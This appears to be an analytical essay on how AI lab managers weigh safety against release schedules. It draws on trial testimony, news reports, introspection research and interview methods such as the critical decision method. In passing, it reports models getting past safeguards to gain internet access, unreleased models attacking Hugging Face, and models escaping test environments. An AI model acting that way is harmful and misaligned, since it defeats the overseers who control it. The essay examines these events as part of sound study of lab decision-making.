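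Musk's reported view is a much stronger form of the belief about the less careful rival from the Thursday release. There, the belief was a reason to ship on time. In Musk's version, it makes safety work pointless for anyone who is behind, so a concern about safety hardly needs an answer. Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, recalled challenging Musk at the meeting because racing seemed unsafe, and testified that Musk called him a "jackass". That would fit well with Schein's sign of a basic assumption, which is contempt for the person who questions it. But Brockman was a defendant, Achiam has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, and both were recalling a meeting from eight years earlier. Their accounts agree that Musk wanted to hurry, though two witnesses for the same side confirm this less strongly than two independent ones would.

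Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Altman testified to a different belief, that becoming a for-profit company was the only way to raise the money needed to develop safe and powerful AI. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to see commercial success as part of the safety effort. On this view, product launches compete with safety research for time but also pay for it, so complaints about commercial pressure are much less persuasive.

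Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, rejected a premise of that reasoning under cross-examination. She agreed that developing commercial products required enormous computing power but said that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". If Campbell is right, the company could have given up some commercial work without giving up its purpose. Altman has stated his belief, so it is no longer tacit, but an investigator could still ask how often it is the deciding factor in a launch.

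### Fears about unreleased models

By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources described debates about whether to keep future models for internal use only, and even about whether to train new ones. Some thought the problem of controlling such models could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training them.

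The employees were mostly talking about decisions that executives had yet to make, so none of this is a breach or an override yet. They feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These are different complaints. An executive who understands the danger and chooses profits anyway would be overriding a concern, while one who is out of touch assumes something that makes the concern look exaggerated and might change course after seeing better evidence. The report does not include enough about the executives' own reasoning to tell which description fits them.

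OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Anthropic's first statement contradicts the assumption that danger begins at release. Both companies already had a strong reason to drop that assumption, since Mills notes that unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

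Two dozen sources are a lot for a news report, so Mills was probably not hearing just one person's grievance. But they are not a random sample of staff. Frightened employees have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones, and some of the sources who described the debates worked outside the two companies. Readers also can't tell how many sources came from each company or how many had taken part in a release decision. The sources had reasons to stay anonymous. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI has defended the firings, while the researchers say their dismissal will make others afraid to raise concerns.

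### When labs accepted the cost

OpenAI's conduct in August and September 2026 suggests that it does not always put schedules first. It paused some training in August. In September, its latest model got past new safeguards and gained access to the internet, and a review found earlier cases that nobody had noticed. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September, it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns that its own researchers had raised.

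According to the Times, some months before the attack on Hugging Face, executives answered a staff concern by citing the release date, but in September they gave up a release because of staff concerns. The September decision matches what OpenAI says about safety. It also had a downside for OpenAI, though it's hard to say how large. OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to hold back a model that its researchers considered insecure, since customers would have had to deal with the consequences.

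One rule that fits both decisions is to carry on when someone warns of a danger and stop once the danger has caused incidents. The employees who wrote about monitoring were predicting trouble, whereas by September OpenAI had seen a series of incidents. This rule resembles the Thursday manager's assumption that unease without a measurement is weak evidence. If executives do follow it, they will make large sacrifices for safety but still act too late whenever the first incident is serious.

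The attack on Hugging Face may instead have changed how OpenAI's executives think, so that they would now take a warning seriously even without an incident. They may also have been responding to public and political attention, which made it harder to carry on. A future warning could help distinguish these explanations if it came when nothing had gone wrong recently and few outsiders were watching. The executives would probably act on it if they had learned from the attack, but not if they need an incident or outside attention to act.

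Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is closer to such a test, because Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. But Anthropic's models had also escaped from test environments that year, and the whole industry was under scrutiny, so outside pressure as well as caution may have contributed to the delay.

A pause is no better than a release as direct evidence of a lab's motives. It would be inconsistent to accept every launch as proof that a lab cares only about money but dismiss every delay as public relations. An analyst can learn about motives from either decision when the lab gives something up by making it and competing explanations predict the opposite decision.

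### What interview studies have covered

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed practitioners at companies that developed or used AI about similar pressures. They found that companies often dealt with ethical problems only after press coverage or other outside pressure forced them to. The suggestion that OpenAI needs an incident before it stops fits this pattern.

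*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. They also found it hard to express ethical problems as numbers, in workplaces that rewarded people for meeting numerical targets. This last difficulty suggests where an assumption like the Thursday manager's might come from. A manager who works towards measured goals all year may discount an unmeasured worry without deciding to.

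Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed and interviewed software engineers more broadly, across several continents, for *It's about Power* (2023). The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to military uses of their work. Many could identify a problem but lacked the power to fix it, partly because of fears for their own position and what their organisations rewarded. Engineers who stay silent in a launch review may therefore not agree with the decision.

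All three studies are now mainly of historical interest for AI labs. They covered a wide range of companies and ethical problems, and they predate labs' decisions about models that could break out of a test environment. They also concentrated on people who noticed or raised problems. These people can describe how a decision felt to a subordinate, but they often have to guess what the person who overruled them was thinking. The Times and Axios reports have the same limitation.

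No independent study appears to have interviewed decision-makers at the leading AI labs about specific safety trade-offs, even in 2025 and 2026. The trial came closest because lawyers could question executives under oath about particular events, but the lawyers were trying to win and had little reason to explore answers that helped neither side. Executives received the emails about monitoring, but nobody outside OpenAI has reported asking them what they thought could go wrong during the tests.

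## Why do people give reasons other than those that guide them?

Even if someone did ask those executives, their answers might be misleading, because people often explain a decision with reasons that had little to do with it. Suppose this time that the rival's launch was decisive in the Thursday release, and that the manager would otherwise have held the update back. When a colleague asks on Friday why it went out, the manager says that it passed the tests and that the team added monitoring, but doesn't mention the rival.

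This could happen in at least four ways. The manager may not know that the launch influenced the decision, or may know but avoid a subject that would embarrass people. They may be ashamed of having traded safety for speed. Or they may have made so many similar decisions that this one took hardly any conscious reasoning. Researchers have studied all four, though mostly in students, shoppers and managers in other industries.

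### The manager may not know

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. On their account, people explain a choice by picking a cause that seems plausible, rather than by remembering how they made it. The explanation will be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and probably wrong otherwise.

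In their best-known experiment, which they presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which pair was of the best quality, and explained why. From left to right, the pairs attracted 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, according to figures that Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani's *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* takes from a later article by the two psychologists who ran the experiment. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether it might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

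The percentages correspond to roughly 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If position had made no difference, about 13 people would have chosen each pair, so many of the 21 who picked the pair on the far right might have picked it anyway. Position influenced the group, but we can't tell from the experiment which individuals were wrong to deny it. The effect is also less dependable than its fame suggests. Nakajima and colleagues mention one replication with mixed results and another in which the bias appeared only when people were short of time.

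People also make the opposite mistake and cite influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a short documentary while a power saw made a noise in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on how the students rated the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. The Thursday manager may likewise sincerely cite the extra monitoring as a reason, even though the update would have gone out without it.

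The influence of other people seems especially easy to miss. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present. Latané and Darley asked participants in every way they could think of whether the others had affected them, and the participants kept denying it. A tester who drops an objection in a meeting of eight people might be just as sure that the other seven didn't influence the decision.

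Nisbett and Wilson were fairly open about the weaknesses of their experiments. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were bad at predicting what would influence people. They also accepted that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, went further, calling the review of earlier research selective and arguing that the new data did not hold up once one allowed for participants responding to cues about what the experimenter expected.

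**Choice blindness.** *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch people explaining a choice they had not made. The researchers showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

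Participants noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including swaps they reported noticing only afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some participants cited features that only the wrong photograph had. Others gave a reason that fitted their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn face. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants were just afraid to say something odd was going on.

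For anyone who interviews decision-makers, the experiment mainly shows that a confident and detailed explanation may still be false. It doesn't show that people make up their reasons for ordinary choices. Choosing a face is quick and has no consequences, whereas a manager who had approved an update would notice if it failed to appear.

### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the failures came largely from asking people to report things they had never had in mind. In their model, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, and they can often recall it shortly afterwards. But when people are asked "why did you do that?", they have to infer an answer if they never thought about the cause. They may also infer one when they have a usable memory, because inferring is less work.

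There is strong evidence that, under the right conditions, people can accurately report what guides them. In one card-sorting experiment, participants stated the rule they were following before sorting each card. They then sorted the card as they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Ericsson and Simon also predicted that thinking aloud would not change how people perform a task, as long as nobody asked them to explain themselves. In 2011, Ericsson and two colleagues tested this by pooling 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while working with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud slowed people down, but its effect on performance was indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of −0.03). People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent group.

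This result supports only part of the argument, because people could think aloud without changing their performance and still leave thoughts out. But the difference between voicing thoughts and explaining them matters in a launch review. If an observer asks the manager to justify the release while the manager is still deciding, the manager may think harder and decide differently. That might be good for the lab, but the observer would no longer be studying the decision the manager would otherwise have made.

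More recent evidence suggests that people know their own reasons better than Nisbett and Wilson concluded. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films. The options differed in nine respects, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then rated how much each had counted, and the researchers compared these ratings with the weights they estimated from the choices. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of weights rose and fell exactly in line.

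About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages fell only slightly when the researchers left these people out. Morris and colleagues also paid other people to study the same choices and guess the weights. These observers did worse than the choosers, which suggests that the choosers weren't just working out their reasons from their own behaviour.

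The conditions made accurate answers easier, though, because all nine features were on the screen and the participants had just made 100 similar choices. A lab manager might make only a handful of major release decisions a year, without a complete list of what could have influenced them. If an interviewer's list covers test results, monitoring and user demand but omits the rival, the manager could rate every item accurately and still leave out the factor that decided the release.

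Both sides of the argument are partly right. People can miss an influence they weren't attending to and will still explain the choice fluently. But they can also report their thoughts fairly well as they occur and, in some choices, how much each factor mattered. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment did not test introspection about deciding, because it asked people what had caused their decision. That may be a good philosophical defense of introspection, but someone investigating a safety decision wants to know the causes.

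If the rival's launch influenced the Thursday manager without their noticing, perhaps by making a delay seem worse than it would have a week earlier, the manager will sincerely deny that it mattered. The manager will probably give reasons that a colleague who wasn't in the room could have guessed. If the manager spent Wednesday evening reading about the rival's model, they should be able to recall that, at least if someone soon asks what was on their mind. They could still be wrong about whether it changed the outcome.

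### The subject may be off limits

Argyris reported finding the same defensive theory-in-use in nearly all professionals, and he called it Model I. It has four governing values: achieve your purpose as you define it, win and don't lose, suppress negative feelings, and be rational. People who act on these values try to keep control of a conversation. They also protect themselves and others from embarrassment without checking whether the others want protection.

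The manager's Friday answer satisfies all four. Saying "I didn't trust the two testers' judgement, and the rival had me worried" would hurt two colleagues and start an argument that the manager might lose. It would also sound less rational than a list of passed tests. The manager may have given this answer without planning it. Argyris thought people become so skilled at such behaviour that they do it automatically.

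*Skilled Incompetence* (1986) describes how a group can put a subject beyond discussion. Someone in charge gives a contradictory message, and everyone acts as if it were consistent. They won't discuss the contradiction, or the fact that they can't discuss it. At the invented lab, a manager might tell testers, "raise anything that worries you, but we can't slip past Thursday". Asking which instruction takes priority would suggest that the manager doesn't mean the other, so the testers don't ask. Nobody can mention this silence either, because that would bring up the contradiction. If a visitor asks whether staff are free to raise concerns, everyone says yes.

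Much of Argyris's evidence came from managers who wrote out a difficult conversation in one column and their unspoken thoughts in another. The second column often contained what the conversation needed. These exercises show convincingly that people hold back, but they can't show how common this is, because the managers often worked in organisations that Argyris was advising.

The theory is also easy to abuse. An analyst who already believes it can take a denial as defensiveness and silence as proof that the subject is undiscussable. To be useful, the theory has to predict something that might turn out false. For example, it predicts that the manager and the testers will answer differently in private than in front of each other, even when none of them has reason to fear punishment. If the manager says the same thing in private, to a trusted colleague and in the meeting, defensive reasoning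 is a poor explanation.

### The trade may be hard to admit

People treat some values as things that nobody should exchange for money. The psychologist Philip Tetlock called such an exchange a taboo trade-off. He distinguished it from a tragic trade-off, which is between two of these protected values, such as one person's life and another's.

Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked participants to judge a hospital administrator. In one version, he had to choose between paying for a transplant to save a child and spending the money on other hospital needs. In another, he could save only one of two sick children. The researchers also varied what he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. Participants respected him more for taking his time when the choice was between two children, but less when it was between a child and money, even if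 he saved the child.

A manager in a similar position would have a reason to hide the trade-off itself, as well as its result. If people will blame the manager for even weighing safety against a launch date, the best answer is to deny having done so by saying "we would never ship something unsafe". The manager could also describe the trade-off as a tragic one between two safety concerns. "Delay would have left the market to a less careful company" sounds much better than "delay would have lost us customers".

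A manager may say this because it is true. Anthropic made a detailed argument of this kind in its scaling policy, and showing that the argument is convenient does not refute it. The experiment also differs from a launch review, because its participants judged a stranger who might let a particular child die, whereas the manager accepted an unmeasured risk to unknown customers' files. Finally, the study measured how observers react. It is reasonable to infer that decision-makers foresee this reaction and adjust what they say, but the experiment did not test that.

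The taboo may be weak inside a lab. In the emails about monitoring, OpenAI's executives reportedly cited the release date openly to colleagues, while the company's public reply stressed safety. If reluctance to admit a trade-off explains the Thursday manager's answer, we would expect the manager to mention the rival to other managers but not to a journalist or a regulator.

### The reasoning may have dropped out with practice

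When people repeat a mental task, they stop going through each step. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that this leaves them with less to report. In an experiment they described, participants learned lists of paired items, arranged so that pairs from earlier lists could help them with a later one. Most said they had used at least one of these links. Another group practised the final list for ten more rounds after learning it and reported significantly fewer links, apparently because they had begun to go straight from the first item of each pair to the second.

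Memorising pairs is much simpler than judging a release, but something similar may happen to a manager who has approved fifty updates. On the first few, the manager perhaps asked how quickly the team could withdraw the update, who it would affect and what the rival was doing. By the fiftieth, the manager looks at the test results and the calendar and feels that the update is fine to release. If asked why, the manager may be able to say only that it looked like a normal release.

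An interviewer who pushes for a fuller answer may get a wrong one. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who played a wheel-of-fortune game in which patterns signalled whether he would win. He learned to anticipate the wins correctly, but when the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the others, he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that did not match the actual signals. Similarly, a manager who wants to be helpful could draw on the lab's safety framework and describe a quick judgement as an orderly review of thresholds and mitigations that they never carried out.

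If practice is the explanation, veterans should have less to say than newcomers about how they reach the same kind of decision. The manager's notes from early releases may also include steps that the manager now skips, whereas an influence the manager never noticed would be missing from those notes too. Practised judgement may still be poor, because a manager may not hear for months, or ever, that an update caused harm, while the boy received clear feedback after every turn.

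### When is it a lie?

To lie is to say something you believe is false so that someone else will believe it. A manager who never noticed the rival's influence, or whose judgement has become automatic, isn't lying on Friday. Defensiveness and shame are harder to classify, because a manager may know that the launch mattered and still say only true things, such as that the update passed its tests and the team added monitoring. That can be dishonest without being a lie, particularly if the colleague had asked directly about the rival.

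So a mismatch between what the manager says and does is not enough to show that the manager is lying. The analyst may have been wrong to think the rival's launch was decisive. To show lying, the analyst needs evidence of what the manager knew. If the manager wrote to a friend on Wednesday night "we're only shipping tomorrow because of them", and on Friday told the colleague that the rival had played no part, it would be hard to think of an innocent explanation.

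An honestly mistaken explanation can do as much damage as a lie to anyone who relies on it. Colleagues who believe the Friday answer will expect the next update to ship as soon as it passes its tests. If no rival has launched anything that week, the manager may hold the update back, and neither the colleagues nor the manager will be able to say what changed.

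## How can an interview bring out what was left unsaid?

Simply asking the Thursday manager "what were you assuming?" usually works badly, because the manager has to search their own beliefs without knowing which ones matter. They will probably say something respectable about tests and monitoring, much like Friday's answer.

Questions about one real decision work better because the manager can answer them from memory, describing when a message arrived, what it contained and what the manager did next. The investigator can then work out the assumptions from these details.

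Experts leave out a great deal even when they try to be complete. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes three surgeons teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers compared the surgeons' teaching with a list of 46 steps compiled with the help of three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 73% of the decisions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 51% of the actions. In later interviews, they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% once the interviewers asked structured follow-up questions.

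That is a large improvement, though it comes from only three people, and a third of the steps were still missing. The researchers could count the missing steps because they had a list, but nobody has a complete list of a manager's assumptions.

### The critical decision method

The critical decision method is an interview that takes an expert through one real, difficult decision several times. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989) described it in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* as a variant of an older technique for studying critical incidents, with added questions about what experts notice and how they recognise a situation. According to Gary Klein's web page *Critical Decision Method*, the method grew out of research for the US Army on officers who command firefighters at a fire.

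Those officers rarely reported comparing options. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) explains that they usually recognised a situation as typical, thought of the usual response, and at most pictured it before acting. One rescue commander had to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass. He thought of the standard harness and saw that it wouldn't work, rejected a second piece of equipment, then pictured a ladder belt working and used it. He never weighed the three against each other. An experienced lab manager may decide similarly, so the interviewer shouldn't assume that the manager compared options.

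The interviewer first needs a suitable incident. Experts handle routine cases automatically and have little to say about them, while in a completely new situation they are novices. Klein and MacGregor therefore look for unusual cases between these extremes, where someone with less experience might have failed. They also look for mistakes, and they prefer incidents from the previous three months. The Thursday release would qualify, because the policy didn't settle it and a different manager might have waited.

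Letting the manager alone choose the incident is risky. Klein and MacGregor warn that experts may pick events because they are easy to recall, and a manager may also prefer a story that ends well. An investigator at a lab could instead list the recent releases where somebody had raised a concern and choose a few at random.

The manager then tells the whole story without interruption. This established the interviewer as a listener rather than an interrogator with the fire officers, and made the officers more cooperative. On the second pass, the interviewer and the manager build a timeline of what happened and what the manager knew at each point. For the Thursday release, it would include the testers' warning, the test results, the rival's launch, the meeting and the approval.

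Next, the interviewer marks the decision points, the moments when someone could have acted differently, even if the manager never considered doing so. On Wednesday afternoon, for example, the manager could have asked someone to measure how often the update changed the wrong files. At each point, the interviewer asks what the manager noticed, what they were trying to achieve, what else they could have done, and what information they would have liked.

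It also helps to ask interviewees whether the situation reminded them of an earlier one. A fire officer ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered a billboard that had crashed into the street when its supports burned away. The Thursday manager might remember a release in which testers worried and nothing went wrong. That memory would help explain the manager's trust in monitoring.

On the last pass, the interviewer changes one detail at a time and asks what the manager would have done. In a study of officers fighting wildfires, Klein and MacGregor found it especially useful to ask what would have happened without a particular action, because the answer revealed what the officer had expected. They also asked how a less experienced officer might have behaved. These answers are predictions, and people can be wrong about what they would have done.

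The method has to rely on the officer's memory, because nobody can schedule an emergency and officers are usually unwilling to think aloud during one. Klein and MacGregor also found it hard to learn which cues had triggered a quick recognition. They had more success when the officer had time to deliberate. A release decision often takes hours or days, so a lab manager may be easier to interview than a firefighter.

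### Does it find anything that the documents lack?

Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the method with 19 nurses in newborn intensive care at three hospitals. She asked how they recognised necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that killed 20% to 40% of the babies who developed it. The early signs are subtle, and most also appear in babies without the disease.

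Fourteen of the nurses had at least five years' experience in intensive care, and their managers had nominated them as experts. The other five had one to three years' experience. In interviews of up to two hours, Militello asked each nurse for a case in which she had suspected the disease and been right. She then asked for one in which the nurse had been wrong, and one in which she had missed the early signs. The timelines contained 117 points at which a nurse's view of the baby changed, an average of 3.8 per case.

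Nursing textbooks listed the common signs, but they mostly concentrated on the abdomen and often didn't separate early signs from late ones. The nurses knew which combinations mattered. One or two early digestive signs, such as a swelling belly, made them mildly suspicious, and they looked for more. If two or more appeared with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, they usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard abdomen, meant the baby needed immediate attention. They also compared each sign with what was normal for that particular baby.

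The interviews added rules about how much each sign counted and when to act on it. A safety framework that requires "acceptable risk" leaves out rules of this kind.

The study is weaker evidence on other points. Militello didn't count how much of what the nurses said was new, or test whether their rules predicted the disease better than a textbook's list. She was surprised to find few differences between more and less experienced nurses, and suggested that two years might be enough to learn the strategies. She also worked for Klein Associates, which had developed the method.

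The wider evidence is modest too. A literature search in *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing* found only eight separate nursing studies that used the method. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes the method's use with programmers expert at debugging complex systems, which is closer to the work of an AI lab. The method is still in use, and Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, describes training for doctors that drew on such interviews and says it improved how they recognised sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

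Most of these studies asked people to share a skill they had reason to be proud of. A manager explaining why a release went ahead despite two colleagues' objections is in a less comfortable position and may be less forthcoming.

### The Thursday release as an interview

Suppose an investigator interviews the Thursday manager two weeks later, when nobody has yet reported any damage. The manager's answers here are invented, and most real managers would be less forthcoming.

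| | Question | Manager's answer | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take me through it, from when you first heard about the files to when you signed off. | "A tester messaged me at four on Wednesday. The last tests passed at six. We met at nine on Thursday, added monitoring and shipped at noon." | No assumption yet, but the start of a timeline |
| 2 | What else was going on at work on Wednesday? | "The competitor's launch. Nobody talked about anything else at lunch." | An event missing from the first account |
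| 3 | What did you make of the tester's message when you read it? | "Two people out of six, and no figures. It sounded like a feeling they had about the model." | Unease that nobody has measured is weak evidence |
| 4 | What could they have told you that would have made you hold the update? | "A rate. If it had been one task in fifty, I'd have stopped it." | The testers must show danger; the team need not show safety |
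| 5 | How long would it have taken to get that figure? | "About a week, I think." | The testers could not have met that standard by Thursday |
| 6 | What did you expect the monitoring to show, and when? | "Complaints, mostly. Anything serious turns up in the first three days, and that's what the template gives us." | Monitoring will catch trouble in time |
| 7 | Suppose you couldn't have withdrawn the update. What would you have done? | "Waited. But we can pull one back within an hour." | The lab can reverse the release |
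| 8 | If it had gone wrong before you pulled it, what did you picture happening? | "A few customers losing an afternoon restoring their files. Annoying, but not a disaster." | That much harm is a price worth paying |
| 9 | What was the case against waiting a week? | "People would have spent that week getting used to the other product, and that company tests far less than we do." | Delay helps a less careful rival |
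| 10 | If the competitor had launched a month earlier, and everything else had been the same? | "Then I'd probably have given the testers their week." | The timing of the rival's launch may have decided the matter |

Questions 4 and 5 are most useful together. After question 4, the manager seems open to evidence, but the answer to question 5 shows that nobody could have produced that evidence before the release. The manager may not have noticed this before the interview.

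Question 7 takes away something that everyone at the lab relies on, which gives the manager a reason to mention it.

The answer to question 8 contains another assumption, that customers have backups of their files. The interviewer could ask "restore them from where?", but should leave that question until the end, because once the manager sees the problem, they may describe the rest of the decision differently.

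Some answers need follow-up. The three days in answer 6 come from the template and may not reflect what the manager believes. Answer 9 gives both the loss of customers and the rival's poor testing as reasons. To separate them, the interviewer could ask what the manager would have done if the rival tested just as thoroughly. If the manager would still have shipped on Thursday, the rival's poor testing probably wasn't the main reason.

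If the interviewer had asked about policy instead, such as how the manager balances safety against speed or what happens when a tester raises a concern, the manager would probably have said that safety comes first and that the lab takes every concern seriously. A manager who had held the update back could have given the same answers.

Policy questions are still worth asking, because the answers reveal the manager's espoused theory, which can be compared with the decision. The interviewer should ask them after the questions about the incident, because a manager who has just recited the framework may describe Thursday's events to match it.

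### Drawing out withheld thoughts

The manager may have left something out of those answers to avoid embarrassing a colleague. Argyris's two-column case is designed to bring out thoughts that someone had but kept to themselves.

The manager picks one difficult conversation, such as the one with the two testers on Thursday morning, and writes a few lines about what they wanted from it. They then write what each person said, as nearly as they can remember, on the right-hand side of a page, and what they thought but didn't say on the left. The investigator goes through the page with the manager and asks what stopped them from saying each thing, and what might have happened if they had.

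The manager asked, "do you have a figure for how often it happens?" and might write beside it, "I know they don't, and that should settle it." The question would look like an interest in evidence in a transcript, but the manager asked it to end the discussion. If one of the testers writes up the same conversation, the left-hand column might read, "of course not, nobody gave us time to measure it." The manager and the tester have an unspoken disagreement about whose job it was to get the figure.

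The exercise depends on memory, and the left-hand column can only contain thoughts the writer noticed. The exercise therefore helps with assumptions people withhold, but much less with those they are unaware of. The written record could also embarrass the writer, who has to trust whoever will read it.

### Laddering from a preference to a value

Laddering starts with something a person preferred and repeatedly asks why it matters. Psychologists and market researchers use it to connect a concrete choice with the values behind it. The manager preferred shipping on Thursday to shipping a week later, and might answer like this:

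- Thursday mattered because customers were comparing the two products that week.
- That mattered because customers who leave rarely come back.
- Losing them mattered because sales pay for the lab's research.
- The research mattered because a lab at the frontier can influence how everyone else builds AI.

After four questions, the manager has gone from stating a preference about a date to stating a belief about the lab's role in the world. The interviewer stops when the manager starts repeating themselves or says that something simply matters.

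The interviewer should then go back through the steps and ask how the manager knows each one is true. Sales records could show whether customers who leave come back. They might also show that a week's delay loses so few customers that it could hardly affect the research budget. In that case, the manager would have to justify the release some other way.

The higher answers are a less reliable account of what happened on Thursday. People can nearly always think of another reason when someone asks why, and the manager may not have thought about the lab's influence until the fourth question. It is best to treat the top of the ladder as espoused theory until other decisions support it. Repeating the same "why" question can also feel like a cross-examination, so it helps to vary the wording, for example by asking what the lab would have lost.

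### Thinking aloud through a fresh case

Neither of these techniques helps much when a manager has made a kind of judgement so often that they no longer notice its steps. In that case, the investigator can give the manager a new case and ask them to think aloud while they work on it.

The investigator prepares a folder for another invented update, with test results, testers' notes, a release date and news about competitors. The manager first practises thinking aloud on something trivial, such as counting the windows in their home. The investigator then says something like, "Say whatever goes through your mind as you read and decide. Don't plan what to say, and don't explain it to me." If the manager falls silent, the investigator says only "keep talking". Ericsson and Simon argued that asking for explanations can change how people do a task, so the investigator asks about reasons only after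 the manager has decided.

The order in which the manager reads the folder may reveal more than any single remark. If they check the test results, look up the release date and approve the update without opening the testers' notes, the investigator learns that they decided without the notes, which they might never have reported. A second folder with the same evidence but no mention of a rival can show whether the manager then looks at different material.

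The case should leave the decision to the manager's judgement. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, which used observation and thinking aloud, clinicians described the first treatments for suspected sepsis as largely fixed by guidelines. The amount of fluid to give depended more on the individual, and several experts noted that their colleagues might take a different approach. A folder containing a failed test that automatically blocks a release would reveal little about a manager, because it would leave the manager nothing to decide.

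Decisions made from a folder also have no consequences. Nobody is waiting for the release or will be angry about a delay, and the manager knows that someone is listening. A manager who reads every tester's note in this exercise may still skip them when busy at work.

### Questions that change the answer

"Did the competitor's launch put pressure on you?" is a leading question. A defensive manager will say no and an obliging one may say yes, so the investigator learns little from either answer. Question 2 is better because it asks what else was happening that day. If the manager hasn't mentioned the competitor by the end, the investigator can ask directly, but should record who raised the subject. Question 9 is also slightly leading, because it assumes the manager considered waiting. "Did anyone suggest waiting?" would have been safer.

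Hindsight is harder to avoid. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. If the Thursday update had destroyed a customer's files, the manager might remember being more worried than they were. If the update had gone well, they might remember the testers' concern as trivial. Klein and MacGregor found that people seemed to remember critical incidents well even after a year or more, partly because they had thought about and discussed them since. But people can also tidy a story as they retell it.

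The timeline offers some protection, because the investigator can ask what the manager knew at nine on Thursday and what they expected to happen next. Messages from that morning can confirm or correct the answers. Collecting decisions with different results also helps, as Militello did by asking the nurses about cases they had judged correctly, incorrectly and too late.

People may also answer a different question from the one the interviewer meant to ask. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, reports interviews with 17 experts for the research organisation FAR.AI, partly about beliefs that existed "only in people's heads" and in lunchtime conversations. Participants interpreted the questions somewhat differently. McLean defined human-level AI as a system that could do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person, but participants often objected to this definition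 and used their own. McLean also thought the framing of the questions had probably influenced the answers.

McLean asked about the future, where people have no shared event to refer to. Questions about a past decision make this kind of misunderstanding less likely, but still possible. One manager may use "monitoring" to mean an automatic alert, and another to mean that somebody reads the complaints on Monday. The interviewer can ask what would have appeared on the screen, who would have seen it, and what that person would have done.

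### Turning the answers into a finding

After the interviews, someone has to decide which assumptions the answers contain. Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that their analysis of decision points relied largely on inference. Wong (2003), in *Critical Decision Method data analysis*, complained that the two main publications on the method had not explained well how to analyse the interviews, and proposed a more systematic way to sort them into themes.

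One safeguard is to have two people read the transcripts separately, using the same written definitions. For instance, they might mark an answer "burden of proof" whenever the manager says or implies who has to produce evidence. It helps if one reader is sympathetic to AI companies and the other is sceptical, and if neither knows how the release turned out.

Simple agreement between readers can be misleading, because two people who rarely use a label will agree most of the time by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

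kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers each apply the "burden of proof" label to 10 of 40 answers and agree on 34, their raw agreement is 85%. By chance, both would apply it 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time and both would leave it off 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the time, so they would agree by chance 62.5% of the time. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

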